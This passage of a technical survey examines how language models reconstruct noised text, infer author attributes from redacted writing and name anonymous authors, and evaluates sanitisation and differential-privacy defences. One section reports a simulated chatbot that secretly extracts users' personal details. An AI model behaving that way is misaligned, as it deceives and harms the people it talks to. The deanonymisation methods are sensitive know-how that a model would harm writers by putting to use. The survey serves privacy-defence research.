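| Yelp, 1-Diffractor | 20 | 47% → 59% | 88% → 81% |
| Enron, SanText+ | 154 | 7% → 21% | 18% → 22% |
| Enron, embedding noise | 1,541 | 15% → 29% | 33% → 31% |
| Enron, 1-Diffractor | 7 | 9% → 29% | 27% → 25% |

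Restoring the Enron emails helped the static attacker considerably, probably because the restored emails looked more like the ordinary ones it had trained on. The adaptive attacker already handled noised text well and usually gained nothing. The forum posts are weak evidence either way, because the classifier was right only about 24% of the time even on the originals.

The largest fall, from 74% to 26%, came with much more fluent text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, dropped from 1,964 to 276. But the noise had already damaged these reviews so much that a sentiment classifier did no better on them than it would have by calling every review positive.

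That fall can protect the author only if they restore the review privately and publish just the restored version. If the noised review is public, an attacker can skip the restoration and be right 74% of the time.

Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend this second approach. It's safe in theory, because restoration is post-processing and cannot make the best possible attack more successful. Restoration can still help a weak attacker, as it did with the Enron emails.

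### Why reconstruction does not refute differential privacy

A mechanism can satisfy differential privacy even if an attacker often recovers the input. Randomised response at ε = 1, for example, reveals the truth 73% of the time by design. Pang and colleagues describe the randomness of differential privacy as a one-way function that makes the original text nearly impossible to deduce, and suggest that language models may have exposed a vulnerability. But all of these attacks compute a guess from the noised text, so they are post-processing and the stated budget covers them, whatever the model has memorised.

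The privacy budgets were large enough to allow these results. If the 20 words in a CusText group are equally likely, ε = 4 allows an attacker who sees one noised word to recover the original up to 74% of the time. The attack by Tong and colleagues recovered 50.3%, even though it also used clues from the surrounding words, which the guarantee for a single word does not cover.

For a 64-word Wikipedia passage at ε = 8 per word, the document budget is 512 even if no two words are more than 1 apart. Identifying the right passage among ten million equally likely ones requires changing the odds by a factor of about e^16. A budget of 512 therefore cannot stop a model from recognising a passage and reciting the rest.

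An attack would refute a stated guarantee only if it showed that some output was more than e^ε times as likely from one text as from another. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that could in principle do this. An attacker receives a rewritten text and two candidate originals, and guesses which one it came from. The success rate gives an estimated lower bound on ε. A 73% success rate, for instance, implies that ε is at least about 1.

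With 10,000 trials, the estimate cannot exceed about 7.5 even if the attacker is always right, so the test could not show that a stated ε of 1,000 was wrong. The test can still be used to compare methods. Li and colleagues found that two methods that add noise to a representation of a whole sentence scored close to zero, even at a stated ε of 1,000 or more. Methods that choose the output word by word scored much higher at the same stated ε, partly because their ε applies to only one token.

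### Why the measured attacks are not a ceiling

The formula for a single noised word gives a true upper bound for an attacker who sees only that word. When the attacker also sees the context, Tong and colleagues only approximate the best attack. The BERT score measures how well a candidate seems to fit, not Pr[c | x]. The attack also considers only ten candidates, while SanText+ has more than 15,000, so the attack may leave out the word that the context points to.

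Tong and colleagues also report a "bound" of 52.5% for the film reviews at ε = 4, but they calculated it with the same kind of classifier, trained on the sentences under attack, so a better model could recover more. They acknowledge that the tight bound with context is still an open question.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that different attacks use different clues. One of their methods turned "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing". A language model matched this to the right original, but a program that compared embeddings did not. In another example, only the embedding program found the right original. An attacker who combined the two might match more texts correctly than either would alone.

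*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* describes a method that randomises each character, in the hope that a language model can restore common words but not rare, sensitive ones. The paper makes a stronger assumption, arguing that if language models cannot reconstruct the original text, other methods are very unlikely to do better. In its tests, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B recovered sensitive words at close to the rate expected for random strings of characters.

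But names, unlike random strings, come from a limited set. In the paper's example, the noise changed "Harlan" to "W_rlan", and the language model guessed "Halld". An attacker with a list of names could look for six-letter names ending in "rlan" and find only a few, including Harlan, so simple software might recover a name that the language model missed.

Newer models may also recover words that older ones could not. In the Wikipedia tests at ε = 12, the share of items restored rose from 23% with LLaMA-2 70B to 56% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a year later. The low recovery rates at ε = 4 may rise too, since the total privacy budget for 64 words is still at least 256 if the words are a distance of 1 apart.

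### Recovered words and inferred attributes

Many recovered words reveal nothing about the author. Someone who restores "Copenhagen" in a passage about Eurovision learns where the contest took place but not where the writer lives. Because SanText+ treats any rare word as sensitive, recovering an unusual adjective in a film review counts as much as recovering a name.

An attacker can also learn an attribute without recovering any of the original words, for instance by guessing the wrong suburb but the right city. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of sanitised text should look beyond surface-level word matches.

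The two measures diverged widely in the Yelp experiment. With embedding noise at the smallest budget, the noised reviews had an average semantic similarity to the originals of only 0.17, where 1 means identical in meaning, yet the adaptive attacker named the right author 74% of the time. Restoring the reviews raised the similarity to 0.24 but reduced the attacker's success to 26%.

Punctuation and contractions may explain part of this. In an Enron email noised by the same mechanism, "we'd" became "voyeur'd" and "we're" became "jewellery're". The endings and much of the punctuation survived, and a writer's habits in using contractions and punctuation can help to identify them. A language model that rewrites the text may replace those habits with its own. The noise also left "bolinas", the name of a small town in California, unchanged, so an attacker could guess roughly where the writer lived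 without recovering any of the original words.

Even the best possible method for recovering words may not be the best way to infer an attribute of the author. Suppose an author names their own suburb in a post, and an attacker who reads the noised version gives "Bondi" a 40% chance of being the original word, and "Brunswick" and "Footscray" 30% each. If the attacker restores the most likely word, "Bondi", and infers the city from it, they will guess Sydney. But the other two suburbs are both in Melbourne, so Melbourne is the more likely city, at 60%.

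The two tasks do have a mathematical connection. Let A be the attribute, T the original text and Z the noised text. If Z depends on A only through T, the data-processing inequality gives

I(A; Z) ≤ I(T; Z).

A noised text that revealed almost nothing about the original as a whole would therefore reveal almost nothing about the author's attributes. But a low word recovery rate does not show that a text reveals that little. With CusText at ε = 0, an attacker recovers only 5% of the words if the 20 words in each group are equally common, but still learns which group each word came from.

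## What language models infer from redacted and rewritten text

Researchers can measure attribute inference directly by giving a language model a sanitised text, asking it about the author and checking the answers. Like any attack on redacted text, this test gives only a lower limit on what the text reveals. The result also depends on what the researchers removed and what the attacker already knew, so an accuracy figure means little unless both are reported.

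### The first large measurement

The first large study of this kind, by Staab and colleagues, dates from 2023. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recorded what they could infer about each author's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave nine language models only the comments.

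GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer for 85.5% of the attributes they were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched for 95.2%. Its accuracy ranged from 63% for income to 98% for sex. The researchers had seen which forum each comment came from and had searched the web in the harder cases. GPT-4 couldn't see the forum names or search the web, but it still inferred many of the 51 attributes that the researchers had worked out only from a forum's name.

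Those figures are for unredacted comments. The researchers then masked the comments with Azure's recogniser and tested GPT-4 again on the five attributes the tool covers: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. They had also rated how hard each attribute was to infer, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

| Difficulty | Accuracy on original comments | Accuracy on redacted comments |
|---|---|---|
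| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Redaction helped most at level 1, where authors tended to state the attribute directly, but GPT-4 was still right 44% of the time there. It also helped at level 4, where people had often needed to look something up, such as a local drink. Masking the name of a local event, for example, removes what an attacker would look up. The hardest level contained at most 20 attributes, so the drop in accuracy of about eight points there represents one or two answers.

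These percentages cover only attributes that a person had already inferred from the original comments. The researchers recorded a location for fewer than half of the profiles, so GPT-4's 55% on redacted locations applies to those profiles and not to Reddit users in general. The labels were also the researchers' own judgements, which the commenters never confirmed. On the other hand, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and accuracy in the study rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest.

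Staab and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can talk to the author. In 224 conversations, GPT-4 played both a friendly chatbot secretly trying to find out personal details and a user instructed not to reveal them. The chatbot correctly inferred the user's location, age or sex about 59% of the time. No real people took part, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### An attacker who knows three facts

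Many attackers already know something about the person they are investigating. Xin and colleagues consider an attacker who has a collection of sanitised medical records and knows three facts about one patient, perhaps from social media. The attacker looks for the record that best fits those facts and reads the rest of it.

The experiments used MedQA, a set of patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions, and WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model split each original document into single facts. The attacker received three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded, and a search program picked the sanitised record that best matched them. Another model then scored how much of the original document that record revealed.

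After Azure's tool for removing identifiers had processed the MedQA records, 74% of the original information was still available, compared with 85% without any sanitisation. The three facts alone revealed about 20%. Releasing the original records therefore added about 65 percentage points to what the attacker knew, and redaction reduced that gain by only 11 points.

The table compares this with other methods. Its last column shows how often a language model answered the exam question correctly from the sanitised description.

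| Method | MedQA information revealed | WildChat information revealed | MedQA questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitisation | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure removes identifiers | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o sanitises and paraphrases | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| Detected personal disclosures replaced by vaguer wording | 45% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o guesses and rewrites for three rounds | 47% | 54% | 62% |
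| Synthetic text without DP | 48% | 17% | 61% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 12% | 42% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 3 | 8% | 12% | 41% |

Azure's tool leaves symptoms, habits and test results unmasked, and these are enough to find the right record. The attacker found it 79% of the time after redaction, compared with 92% before.

MedQA is an unusual test because exam questions rarely name their patients, which leaves the tool little to remove. Masking might prevent more matches in real clinical letters. The score also weights every fact equally, so a blood pressure reading counts as much as a history of drug use. The record states most of these facts openly. The 74% therefore measures what an attacker can read after finding the right record, while the Reddit figures measure what an attacker can infer about facts the text may not state.

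A measure based on shared words would have missed the problem almost entirely. The redacted MedQA records scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means perfect privacy, but even the unsanitised records scored 0.71, mainly because the measure is poor at matching reworded facts to the right record.

### Synthetic text with differential privacy

The last rows of the table come from a different approach, in which Xin and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on the private documents and released new documents that it wrote. Differentially private training limits each document's influence and adds noise. This is the central model of differential privacy, with one document as the protected unit, so it can protect a hospital's collection of records but cannot produce a sanitised version of one author's post.

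Differential privacy lowered the MedQA leakage from 48% to 10%, even at ε = 1,024. The 10% figure is less than the attacker's three facts reveal on their own, so the release added little. The formal guarantee cannot explain the drop, because such a large ε rules out almost nothing. The version without differential privacy omitted both the noise and the limit on each document's influence, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Perhaps the model learned too little about individual records to repeat them.

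It also learned too little to be useful. The language model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with the synthetic descriptions at ε = 1,024, and 44% with no description. One text generated at ε = 3 describes a young man whose examination shows no abnormalities, then reports widespread tenderness and a mass in his abdomen. For WildChat at ε = 3, the synthetic conversations matched the real mix of topics less closely than an equal share of every topic would have.

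GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger model might write better text under the same guarantee. The results show that this method greatly reduces text quality, but they do not establish the smallest loss possible with any differentially private method.

### From attributes to names

An attacker who infers enough attributes can often identify the author. Most recent tests of this use pseudonymous text, which hides the author's name but leaves the other words unchanged. Some experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also remove direct identifiers from the text.

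In one experiment, researchers studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, usernames and personal links from a summary of each user's posts, but kept details such as institutions and interests. An AI agent then searched the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 users (67%), misidentified 25, and gave no answer for almost all the others. About 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

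In other tests, language models matched profiles between two fixed collections. In Lermen and colleagues' best result, the attacker correctly matched 68% of people (recall), and 90% of the proposed matches were correct (precision), while the best method without a language model found almost nobody.

The method's success rate depends heavily on the task. At 99% precision, it matched 45% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

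A smaller experiment used text that had been redacted for a real release. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 that discussed past research. They judged that it identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. A description of a research project can match a published paper even if it contains no names. Nobody could confirm the nine matches with certainty, and they make up only 7% of all 125 interviews.

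### Naming an author from one text

The newest models can name some authors without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no list of candidates and no other writing by the same person. They did not redact the texts, so their results apply to anonymous and pseudonymous writing.

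One test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, or 50.2% if the name had to match exactly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 5%.

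Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of the recent Reddit comments in the sample. The rate was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50, and 2% for those with none. It was also much higher in a forum about the programming language C++ (79%) than in one about anthropology (13%).

A model's familiarity with the author explains much of this variation. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a username from 0 to 3, without showing it any comments. Fable 5.2 named the right account in all five runs for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar.

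More reasoning helped most with accounts that Fable 5.2 had learned a little about, where its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For accounts it had learned a lot about, its accuracy was about 90% at every setting.

Most people have published far less than a prolific Reddit user or an established researcher, so these results suggest that a model working from memory alone can rarely name them. But it can still infer attributes of an author whose other writing it has never read, for example by connecting a mention of a hook turn with Melbourne.

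The attacker can also use the model's reported confidence to tell which answers to trust. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more in about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Someone who wants to expose any few anonymous writers, rather than particular ones, can ignore the other answers.

Removing obvious clues such as self-citations would help only partly. Among 1,559 recent public reviews from scientific journals, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these. It still named 17% of the reviewers who had not cited themselves.

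Using 34 recent research papers, the researchers tested how well a model could identify authors from knowledge of the topic alone, compared with evidence in the full text. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. One of them was an author of the paper 12% of the time, rising to 53% when the model had the title and abstract. When it saw the main text and had to name an author, it succeeded 76% of the time. A tool that masked names and dates would leave most of the evidence in the text in place.

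A differentially private sanitiser would limit even an attacker who knows exactly how each person writes. Given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. If each person on the list were equally likely beforehand, then by the formula for k equally likely values, an attacker could reach 76% only if the document budget ε were at least about 9.4. At ε = 3, no attacker could be right more than about 0.5% of the time.

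The main results therefore come from texts in very different states:

| Study and text | What the researchers or publisher removed | What the attacker guessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, Reddit comments | Nothing | Eight attributes | 85.5% correct |
| Staab and colleagues, Reddit comments | Names, places, dates and similar details | Location | About 55% correct |
| Xin and colleagues, MedQA records | Identifiers that Azure detected | The rest of a record, from three known facts | 74% of information available |
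| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News profiles | Names, usernames and personal links | Identity | 67% identified, at 90% precision |
| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | Some identifying details | Identity | 9 of 33 identified |
| Desai and colleagues, ICML reviews | Nothing | Reviewer's name | 55.5% correct |
| Desai and colleagues, Reddit comments | Nothing | Username | 31% overall, 69% for very active users |

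### Rewriting a text until an attacker fails

If a language model can find clues that a redaction tool misses, the author can use one to find them before an attacker does. In *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) call their version of this idea adversarial anonymisation. It uses one model as an attacker and another as an editor, and the user chooses which attributes to protect.

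In each round, the attacker reads the current text, guesses the attributes and explains which words led to each guess. The editor then removes those clues or makes them more general. The next round starts from the edited text, and neither model receives earlier versions. The process stops when the attacker can no longer infer any of the chosen attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

For the hook-turn post, the attacker might guess Melbourne in the first round and cite "hook turn" as evidence. The editor could change the sentence to "I always get stuck there waiting to turn". If the attacker then makes no guess about the author's location, the process ends.

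Staab and colleagues report that three rounds of this feedback reduced the accuracy of attribute inference from 66.3% to 45.3%. They tested 13 language models and found that even small ones that run on the user's own computer gave better privacy and more useful text than Azure's tool. Participants in a 50-person study also preferred the rewritten texts to Azure's. But an attacker who is still right 45% of the time learns a good deal about many authors. The weaker Yi-34B model also struggled to improve its edits over successive rounds for two of the four attributes examined closely.

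*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) modifies this process to keep the details that a user's request depends on and suppress the rest. Someone who asks for a dentist in Brunswick, for example, has to mention the suburb but not their age.

Another approach is to disguise the author's style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) use a language model to build a short profile of someone's writing habits from a few samples, then rewrite their text to suppress those habits. On blogs and reviews, this reduced the F1 scores of author-identification programs by 60–70% and kept the text readable. It did better than the differentially private methods they compared it with.

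Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing gave less protection against frontier models for some kinds of text. They had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to name the authors. The models' success rate fell from about 41% to 15% on a set of unpublished peer reviews. Opus 5.5's rate fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on research papers. A faithful paraphrase has to keep a paper's claims and methods, which can identify its authors in any style.

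### Testing each replacement

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) presents INTACT, which tests replacements for single words and phrases. It starts with a document in which someone has already marked the personal information. For most marked phrases, a language model generates five replacements, from the most specific to the most general. For "Catholic", the list might begin with "Christian" and end with "believer in a particular faith".

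For each replacement, the model then makes five guesses at the original phrase, using the replacement and the rest of the document. INTACT chooses the most specific replacement for which all five guesses are wrong. If the model guesses the original from every replacement, INTACT uses a general label such as "organisation".

Pilán and colleagues tested INTACT on 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It could use the most specific replacement for 53% of the marked phrases and had to use the label for about 22%. To measure the remaining risk, the researchers trained a classifier on short extracts from other parts of the rulings, covering 2,536 people, and used it to identify the person each sanitised document was about.

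The classifier was right for about 10% of the documents, less than one percentage point more than when the researchers deleted every marked phrase. INTACT kept more of the meaning than deletion did, and the small difference in accuracy is evidence that careful replacement can be almost as safe as deletion against a given attacker.

The annotators had marked 11% of the phrases in the documents. With all of those phrases removed, the risk stayed near 10%, while random guessing would be right only about 0.04% of the time. Most of that risk must therefore have come from text that nobody had marked.

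INTACT's check also tests only whether the model can recover the original words, not whether it can infer attributes. The model may fail to guess "Catholic" from "monotheist", but a reader still learns that the applicant believes in one god. A guess counts as correct only if it shares words or strings of letters with the original, so the check could miss a correct guess that is worded differently.

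### What a failed attack establishes

Passing one of these checks shows only that one model, given one set of instructions, did not infer the author's details. Suppose a post mentions hook turns, and the attacker model in the loop can't link them to Melbourne. It outputs no guess about the author's location, so the loop releases the post unchanged. Any model that can make the link can then infer that the author is in Melbourne.

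If a given attacker fails on all 300 newly sanitised posts in a separate test, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar posts. The posts the loop used for its own checks cannot provide this evidence, because the loop kept editing them until the attacker failed. This upper bound does not apply to a different model, or to the same model with better instructions.

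Researchers often evaluate defences with very similar attackers. Yan and colleagues adapt their attacker's instructions from those of Staab and colleagues, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses almost the same wording in its defence. A defence that works against one of these attackers may work against the others only because they are alike.

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* gives its attacker the same instructions for original and sanitised texts. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what an attacker who had studied the sanitiser could infer. Against word-level noise, attackers who adapted to the sanitiser did far better than those who didn't. An attacker could likewise run a public rewriting tool on posts from many cities and learn which phrases it tends to leave in the text.

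The loop also protects only the attributes on its list. Xin and colleagues saw the effect on MedQA when they asked GPT-4o to protect the same eight attributes as in the original Reddit study. An attacker found the right record 39% of the time from its first three facts, which usually include the patient's age and sex, and 64% of the time from its last three, such as laboratory results. Another gap is that an author's post may also expose a partner or colleague, so *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* checks what an attacker can infer about each person in a text.

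Later models can also be used to identify the author of published text. Opus 5.5 named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later, named 31%. An author who had checked a comment against Opus 5.5 could have concluded that it was safe, only for Fable 5.2 to name the account before the end of the year.

### Hiding an attribute or misleading the attacker

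An attacker can fail because the sanitised text no longer contains the answer or because it suggests a wrong one. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues argue in *Sanitization or Deception?* (Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026) that the attacker's accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

In one hypothetical example, a parent writes, "We've been blessed with our first baby child." Removing the word "first" and making the rest vaguer would widen the range of plausible ages. If an editor instead wrote that the child arrived during the author's mid-term exams, an attacker would confidently guess an age in the early twenties. Both edits hide the real age, but the second could lead an advertiser or employer to treat the author as someone they are not.

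To detect the difference, Paudel and colleagues measure the attacker's accuracy and confidence relative to what the topic alone reveals. If the best guess from the topic is right with probability p, the scores for that topic are

accuracy score = log₂(accuracy / p) and confidence score = log₂(confidence / p).

Each score is averaged over all topics. Suppose 60% of the people who discuss a certain sport are men. An attacker who reads the sanitised posts and is right 60% of the time, with 60% confidence, scores zero on both measures, because the text has added nothing. If misleading edits reduce the attacker's accuracy to 30% but raise its confidence to 90%, the accuracy score is −1 and the confidence score is about 0.58.

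The researchers used synthetic Reddit conversations to test inference of income, gender, age and relationship status. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-4.1 edited the texts, and Llama 3.3 acted as the attacker. When the editing models were told to hide an attribute, the attacker's accuracy and confidence generally fell. Instructions to mislead the attacker reduced its accuracy further, but left its confidence higher than ordinary sanitisation did.

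This suggests that language models can hide an attribute without introducing a false one, although Paudel and colleagues found that sanitisation sometimes misled the attacker. Paudel and colleagues' single-instruction method performed about as well as Staab and colleagues' loop, which processed nearly five times as much text.

The evidence that deception increases confidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper sometimes treats a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that confidence rose, but its statistical test could detect only a fall. A high p-value means that the test found no clear fall, which is not evidence of a rise. The model also generated the confidence figures itself, and they may not reflect how reliable its guesses are.

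*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tries to avoid deception by telling its editor to generalise details but not invent them. For instance, the editor may change "husband" to "partner" but may not change the couple's dog to a cat.

Misleading edits also protect the author only while the attacker does not know about them. In the example above, an attacker who learns that the edits make the usual guess right only 30% of the time can reverse every guess. Since there are two possible answers, the reversed guesses are right 70% of the time, more than the 60% possible from the topic alone.

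Paudel and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the sanitiser works, but the bounds from differential privacy hold even against an attacker who does.

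## Mechanisms that bound inference from a whole document or from marked secrets

A bound that holds against attackers who know how the sanitiser works must come from the sanitiser's randomness. Word-level noise provides such a bound, but its privacy budget grows with every word. Language models make other designs possible. DP-Prompt rewrites a whole document under local DP, DP-Fusion limits the influence of words marked as secret, and a model trained with differential privacy on many people's documents can generate synthetic text.

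### Rewriting a document one token at a time

A language model writes by choosing one token after another. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and it picks token v with probability

Pr[v] = e^(u_v/T) / Σ_w e^(u_w/T),

where u_v is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) uses this ordinary sampling step as the source of randomness. Its mechanism, DP-Prompt, asks the model to paraphrase a private document and clips all the scores to a fixed range from b₁ to b₂ before each choice. The unit of protection is the whole document.

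*DP-GTR* (2025) gives a short proof of the cost per token. Swapping the document for another one changes a token's clipped score by at most b₂ − b₁, and so changes the top of the fraction by a factor of at most e^((b₂−b₁)/T). The sum at the bottom can change by the same factor. Each token therefore costs 2(b₂ − b₁)/T. The model also reads the tokens it has already written, but those are part of the output, so the composition rule applies. A paraphrase of n tokens has a document budget of

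ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

The table applies the formula to a 100-token paraphrase at four settings. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) tested these settings in *DP-Fusion* on 100 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Their attacker had to pick the right names, dates or reference codes from five candidates, so a random guess would succeed 20% of the time.

| Width of score range | Temperature | Budget per token | Budget for 100 tokens | Attacker's success | Output |
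|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 5.7 | 571 | 17% | Garbled |
| 5 | 0.75 | 13.3 | 1,333 | 27% | Garbled |
| 50 | 1.75 | 57 | 5,714 | 29% | Mostly garbled |
| 50 | 0.75 | 133 | 13,333 | 57% | Readable |

Even the smallest of these budgets lets an attacker's odds change by a factor of about 10^248, so the bound rules out nothing. The paraphrases in the experiment were much longer than 100 tokens, and Thareja and colleagues report average budgets above 100,000 for the wider range. In one readable example, the paraphrase still contained the applicant's full name and nationality.

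Readable text needs a large privacy budget because the vocabulary is large. Suppose the model has 50,000 tokens and gives one of them the top score and all the others the bottom score. For the top-scoring token to have even a 50% chance of being chosen, it must be about 50,000 times as likely as each of the others. That requires a budget of about 21.6 per token, or 2,164 for 100 tokens. With a total budget of 3 for the same 100 tokens, the likeliest token at each step would be at most 1.5% more likely than the least likely one, and the output would be a nearly random string.

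Utpala and colleagues obtained their best results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5. The paraphrases fully preserved the sentiment of IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews. An attacker trained only on original reviews became much worse at identifying the author among ten people. The adaptive attacker, trained on paraphrases, still scored about 0.89 on IMDb, down from 0.99, and about 0.73 on Yelp, down from 0.97.

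Those runs had no useful formal guarantee. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-3.5's scores, so Utpala and colleagues could not clip them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store scores within some finite range, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the resulting ε, and it may be enormous. The author also has to send the original post to the model's provider, which the researchers acknowledge defeats the purpose of local privacy.

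An open model on the author's own computer avoids both problems. With clipping and a temperature of 1.5, the open model Flan-T5 reduced the adaptive attacker's score on IMDb to 0.13, close to chance, but the sentiment score also fell to 0.52, where a coin flip would get about 0.5. At a temperature of 0.75 the scores were 0.34 and 0.72. (This attacker worked from sentence embeddings, which Utpala and colleagues found to be a weaker attack than reading the text.)

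Anyone who runs such a model must also turn off the common default of sampling only from the 40 or so most likely tokens. Many programs do this to make the text more fluent, but a token can then have a positive probability for one document and zero for another, so no finite ε applies.

Paraphrasing mainly disguises style, so a good paraphrase of the hook-turn post would still mention the hook turn. One paraphrased restaurant review still mentioned the $3.25 club soda, the seared tuna and the lack of a phone signal. Utpala and colleagues warn that their paraphrasing method may reveal postcodes, bank details or the author's gender.

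Another mechanism, DP-BART, adds noise once to a language model's internal representation of the whole document, so its privacy budget does not grow with output length. In later tests with a budget of 5.9 for a customer review, it produced little except the words "neuron" and "dispatcher", repeated many times.

### Replacing the facts in a document

Those tests come from *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025), which proposes a different way to use the privacy budget. Its mechanism, DP-ST, reduces a document to semantic triples and adds randomness only to these. A triple is a short statement with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "I enjoyed experience".

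DP-ST replaces private triples with public ones collected in advance. The researchers extracted about 13.4 million triples from web pages and sorted them by meaning into 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 clusters. For each private triple, DP-ST finds the cluster closest in meaning and picks a public triple from it with the exponential mechanism, which favours similar triples. A small language model then turns the chosen triples into a short text. This step is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and it makes the output far more readable than word-level noise does.

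DP-ST divides each document's fixed budget evenly among its triples. The table shows results for the smallest budgets, with 50,000 clusters and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The third column gives the highest accuracy that the posterior-odds bound would permit if these were ordinary document budgets and every answer were equally likely. The attacker is adaptive. Another language model rated the coherence of the texts from 0 to 1.

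| Texts and secret | Document budget | Accuracy permitted | Attack on originals | Attack on DP-ST output | Coherence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fiction, which of 3 authors | 3 | 91% | 83% | 54% | 0.54 → 0.46 |
| Trustpilot reviews, author's gender | 5.9 | 99.7% | 73% | 62% | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Yelp reviews, which of 10 authors | 20.8 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 25% | 0.62 → 0.35 |

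The Yelp result is a large improvement on word-level noise. At the same budget, the attacker was still right 70% of the time against TEM, a word-level mechanism. This is probably because DP-ST discards the author's sentences and keeps only a few statements, so little of the writing style survives. The experiments also covered news articles and posts about mental health, but the attacker was right only 10–12% of the time on the original texts there, so those results are weak evidence of protection.

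DP-ST also loses much of the message. A sentiment classifier scored 93.53% on the Yelp reviews with every version of DP-ST, and exactly the same on the gibberish from DP-BART, so it was probably labelling every review positive.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the budgets suggest. Meisenbacher and colleagues call it neighbourhood-aware because it applies only between triples in the same cluster. DP-ST chooses the cluster without any randomness. If all the public triples were equally likely, identifying one would take about 23.7 bits, and knowing its cluster would provide 15.6 of them, even at ε = 0. The final text may obscure this information, but nothing guarantees it. As with the word groups in CusText, there is no finite bound on how distinguishable two posts are if their triples fall in different clusters.

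The output's similarity to the original seems to come mostly from the clustering. A Trustpilot review with three triples has a budget of about 2 for each. With that budget, the most similar triple in a cluster is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the least similar, and a cluster has 268 members on average, so the choice is close to uniformly random. The output stays on topic because all the triples in a cluster have roughly the same topic. Raising the budget tenfold increased the average similarity between original and output only from 0.56 to 0.58.

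In one example, a customer praised a shop that sold supplements their doctor had recommended. At the smallest privacy budget, the outputs of all six versions of DP-ST were about health products, diets or discounts, and one mentioned doctors. Another included the phrase "cardiac diet guidelines", which might lead a reader to suspect a heart condition that the original never mentioned.

There is also a gap for short texts. If the software finds no triples in a document, DP-ST returns the document unchanged.

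### Limiting the influence of marked secrets

DP-Fusion protects marked secrets rather than a whole document. A person or a tagging tool first marks the secrets and sorts them into groups such as names, places and dates. The aim is a paraphrase that draws a little on the secrets without revealing them.

For every token of the paraphrase, the model runs on several versions of the document. In the public version, placeholders hide all the secrets. In each private version, one group is visible and the others stay hidden. Call the public version's probabilities for the next token p_pub and those from the version that shows group i p_i. DP-Fusion mixes them,

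λ_i · p_i + (1 − λ_i) · p_pub,

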